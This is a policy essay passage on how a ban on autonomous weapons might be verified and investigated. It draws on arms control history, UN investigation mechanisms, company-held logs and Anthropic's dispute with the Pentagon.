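*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, published in September 2026 by Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden, examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Its findings should temper hopes for a strong treaty. Some of the agreements let an independent body check compliance, while others require only that states report on themselves or consult when one has a complaint. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

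The researchers did this work in a two-day workshop, and the results depend on how they sorted the agreements. Someone else might have counted the 2006 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Central Asia, since it requires its members to accept international nuclear inspections. The count also gives an 1817 agreement the same weight as the CWC. But one correction would not reverse the trend.

A treaty that lacks oversight can gain it later. The Geneva Protocol had none when it was signed in 1925, and the UN General Assembly supplied an investigation procedure 62 years later. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001, but the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged biological attacks. States that want an AI ban could therefore accept a treaty without oversight and set up investigations separately, though they might have to wait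 a long time for them.

Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, as others did for the convention on cluster munitions. That convention has 111 members by their count, but the United States, Russia and China never signed it. If a treaty on autonomous weapons attracted similar members, its inspectors would have a right to visit mainly countries that are not suspected of violating it.

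In an undated statement from around 2009, China's Foreign Ministry wrote that the Secretary-General's Mechanism should apply only to alleged use by sovereign states, investigate in "the least intrusive manner", protect the interests of the state under investigation, and not duplicate existing verification bodies. Applied to AI, the first condition would exclude an armed group's drones, and the last would let a government argue that every case belongs in the CCW, where it could block a decision. But the ministry also wrote that China had joined the consensus on updating the Mechanism, nominated experts and a laboratory, and sent someone on a training course. China seems to have wanted to limit investigations rather than refuse them, although its position may have changed since then.

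Russia has tried to change who controls the Mechanism. In 2020 it proposed that states should take allegations of biological attacks only through the biological weapons convention, which sends complaints to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The General Assembly's First Committee rejected the text by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran supported the draft but voted against the paragraph on the Security Council, which it considered too dominated by the West. In 2021 and 2022 Russia dropped that paragraph and asked only for a review of the Mechanism's rules, but it lost again, by 64 to 31 and 65 to 30, with 77 abstentions each time. Jakob and colleagues report that several governments saw the proposals as an attempt to undermine trust in the Mechanism. The abstentions are a warning for anyone planning an AI mechanism, because so many governments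 preferred not to take sides.

### An accusation that nobody investigated

In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. It first called a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members. The meeting reached no conclusion because any conclusion required consensus among the members, including Russia, the United States and Ukraine.

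Russia then took its complaint to the Security Council, with a draft resolution to set up a commission of all the Council's members. On 2 November 2022 only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The draft needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

Jakob and colleagues write that no credible evidence supported the allegations. On that view the Council was right to refuse, because an inquiry into a baseless charge gives it publicity and some official standing. But refusing also let Russia keep telling people that the West had blocked an investigation, with no neutral report to contradict it. The commission Russia proposed was unlikely to have produced such a report, since its members would have been governments, including the accuser and one of the accused.

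The Secretary-General's Mechanism could not have filled the gap, because it covers only the use of biological weapons, not their development. An AI mechanism limited to use would have the same gap, unless its rules counted steps such as connecting an AI system to nuclear forces as use.

An easier response is for the accused state to invite outside inspection. When Russia made similar claims about a laboratory in Georgia, the Georgian government invited international observers to visit it. An army accused of a prohibited use of AI could let outside specialists test one of its drones within days of the accusation. The test would not prove what happened in the past, but a refusal would be informative if other states in the same position had accepted.

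### When a company holds the evidence

The CWC requires member states to pass laws that make private chemical plants report what they produce and admit inspectors. But while a company that sells chlorine has no way of knowing where a customer later uses it in an attack, an AI company may have a record of the prohibited act itself, and its servers may have been carrying out the work at the time. The AI company is therefore a witness, and perhaps also a participant with a reason to conceal what happened.

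A treaty could oblige members to make companies freeze relevant records on the day of a request, answer narrow questions about a suspected account, and let an outsider check the answers against hashes stored earlier. The law would also have to protect companies against claims that they broke a customer's confidence. Without such laws, a team from the Secretary-General or the Human Rights Council could only request cooperation. A company's home government could forbid it to reply, especially if that government were the suspect.

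Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how seriously a supplier and a government can disagree over limits on use. The company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. It sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts use of Claude by the military and contractors doing Pentagon work.

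Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

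The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army cannot easily depend on a model its supplier might alter or withdraw during an operation, and that voters choose governments, not companies, to decide how the armed forces fight. The law firm reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But a supplier's continuing connection to its model helps investigators because it produces logs outside the army's control. If governments respond to this dispute by insisting on models that run entirely on their own closed networks, future inquiries will have fewer independent records.

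Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the terms of future use, not an inquiry into a past attack, so it is only indirect evidence of how a government would treat a company that helped investigators. Still, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company considering giving military logs to a UN team would have at least as much reason to fear punishment.

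A use ban in national law would remove part of the conflict. A contract allowing "all lawful purposes" would then exclude the banned use, so the supplier would not have to add that limit itself. But the supplier might still have to report a breach by its largest customer.

### Would findings deter anyone?

Supporters of investigations argue that governments are less likely to use a forbidden weapon if they expect exposure. Syria seems to be weak evidence for this. It joined the CWC on 14 September 2013, after the attack on Ghouta, and surrendered its declared chemical weapons. But it joined two days before the UN published its inspectors' findings, and the American threat of air strikes and pressure from Russia probably mattered much more than the inspectors did.

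The Iran-Iraq War is worse for the argument. UN teams repeatedly confirmed chemical attacks on Iranians from 1984, but Iraq kept using chemical weapons and in 1988 gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja. The United States hoped that Iraq would win and had at first opposed the investigations, so Iraq's leaders had little reason to fear the reports. Critics argue that such findings merely record impunity, and that repeated findings without punishment may even lead other governments to conclude that they can withstand the embarrassment.

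The same reports may have done more good in the long run. Jakob and colleagues think the scale of the attacks and public pressure changed governments' calculations and led the Assembly to adopt the 1987 resolution without a vote. The reports did not save anyone in Halabja, but they made it harder for governments to treat gas as an ordinary weapon of war. Nobody can measure how much of the later progress they caused, because the Cold War was ending at the same time.

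Reputation seems to matter most when the stakes are low. Revill and colleagues found that pressure on governments' reputations had largely worked in environmental and trade disputes, and that domestic politics and international rivalry could weaken that pressure elsewhere. To avoid criticism, a government may give way over a power station permit, but it is much less likely to give up a weapon it thinks it needs to win a war.

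Autonomous weapons also lack the stigma of poison gas. The Syrian government always denied using gas, whereas a former Ukrainian defence minister has openly described tests of drones that choose their own targets. So a finding that software picked the target would embarrass few governments today. That could change if most states signed a ban, and early investigations might help build a stigma by showing the public what such attacks do to people.

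Delay also weakens deterrence. The IIT named those responsible for the Kafr Zeita attack more than nine years after it happened. A general who expects to win within months will not worry much about being named years later, but an individual officer might, because his government could fall and its successor could open the files.

Findings can be useful even when they do not deter future attacks. Eichensehr notes that naming hackers helps other organisations protect themselves, though its deterrent effect is disputed. A report on how a captured drone recognises people could similarly help towns that might be attacked next.

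Fear of exposure may also lead attackers to change their methods. After Syria joined the CWC, its forces turned mainly to chlorine, which was harder to trace than sarin, though they still used some sarin. If armies came to fear investigations of autonomous attacks, some would probably have a soldier approve every target the software proposed. This would save lives only if the soldier rejected some of those targets.
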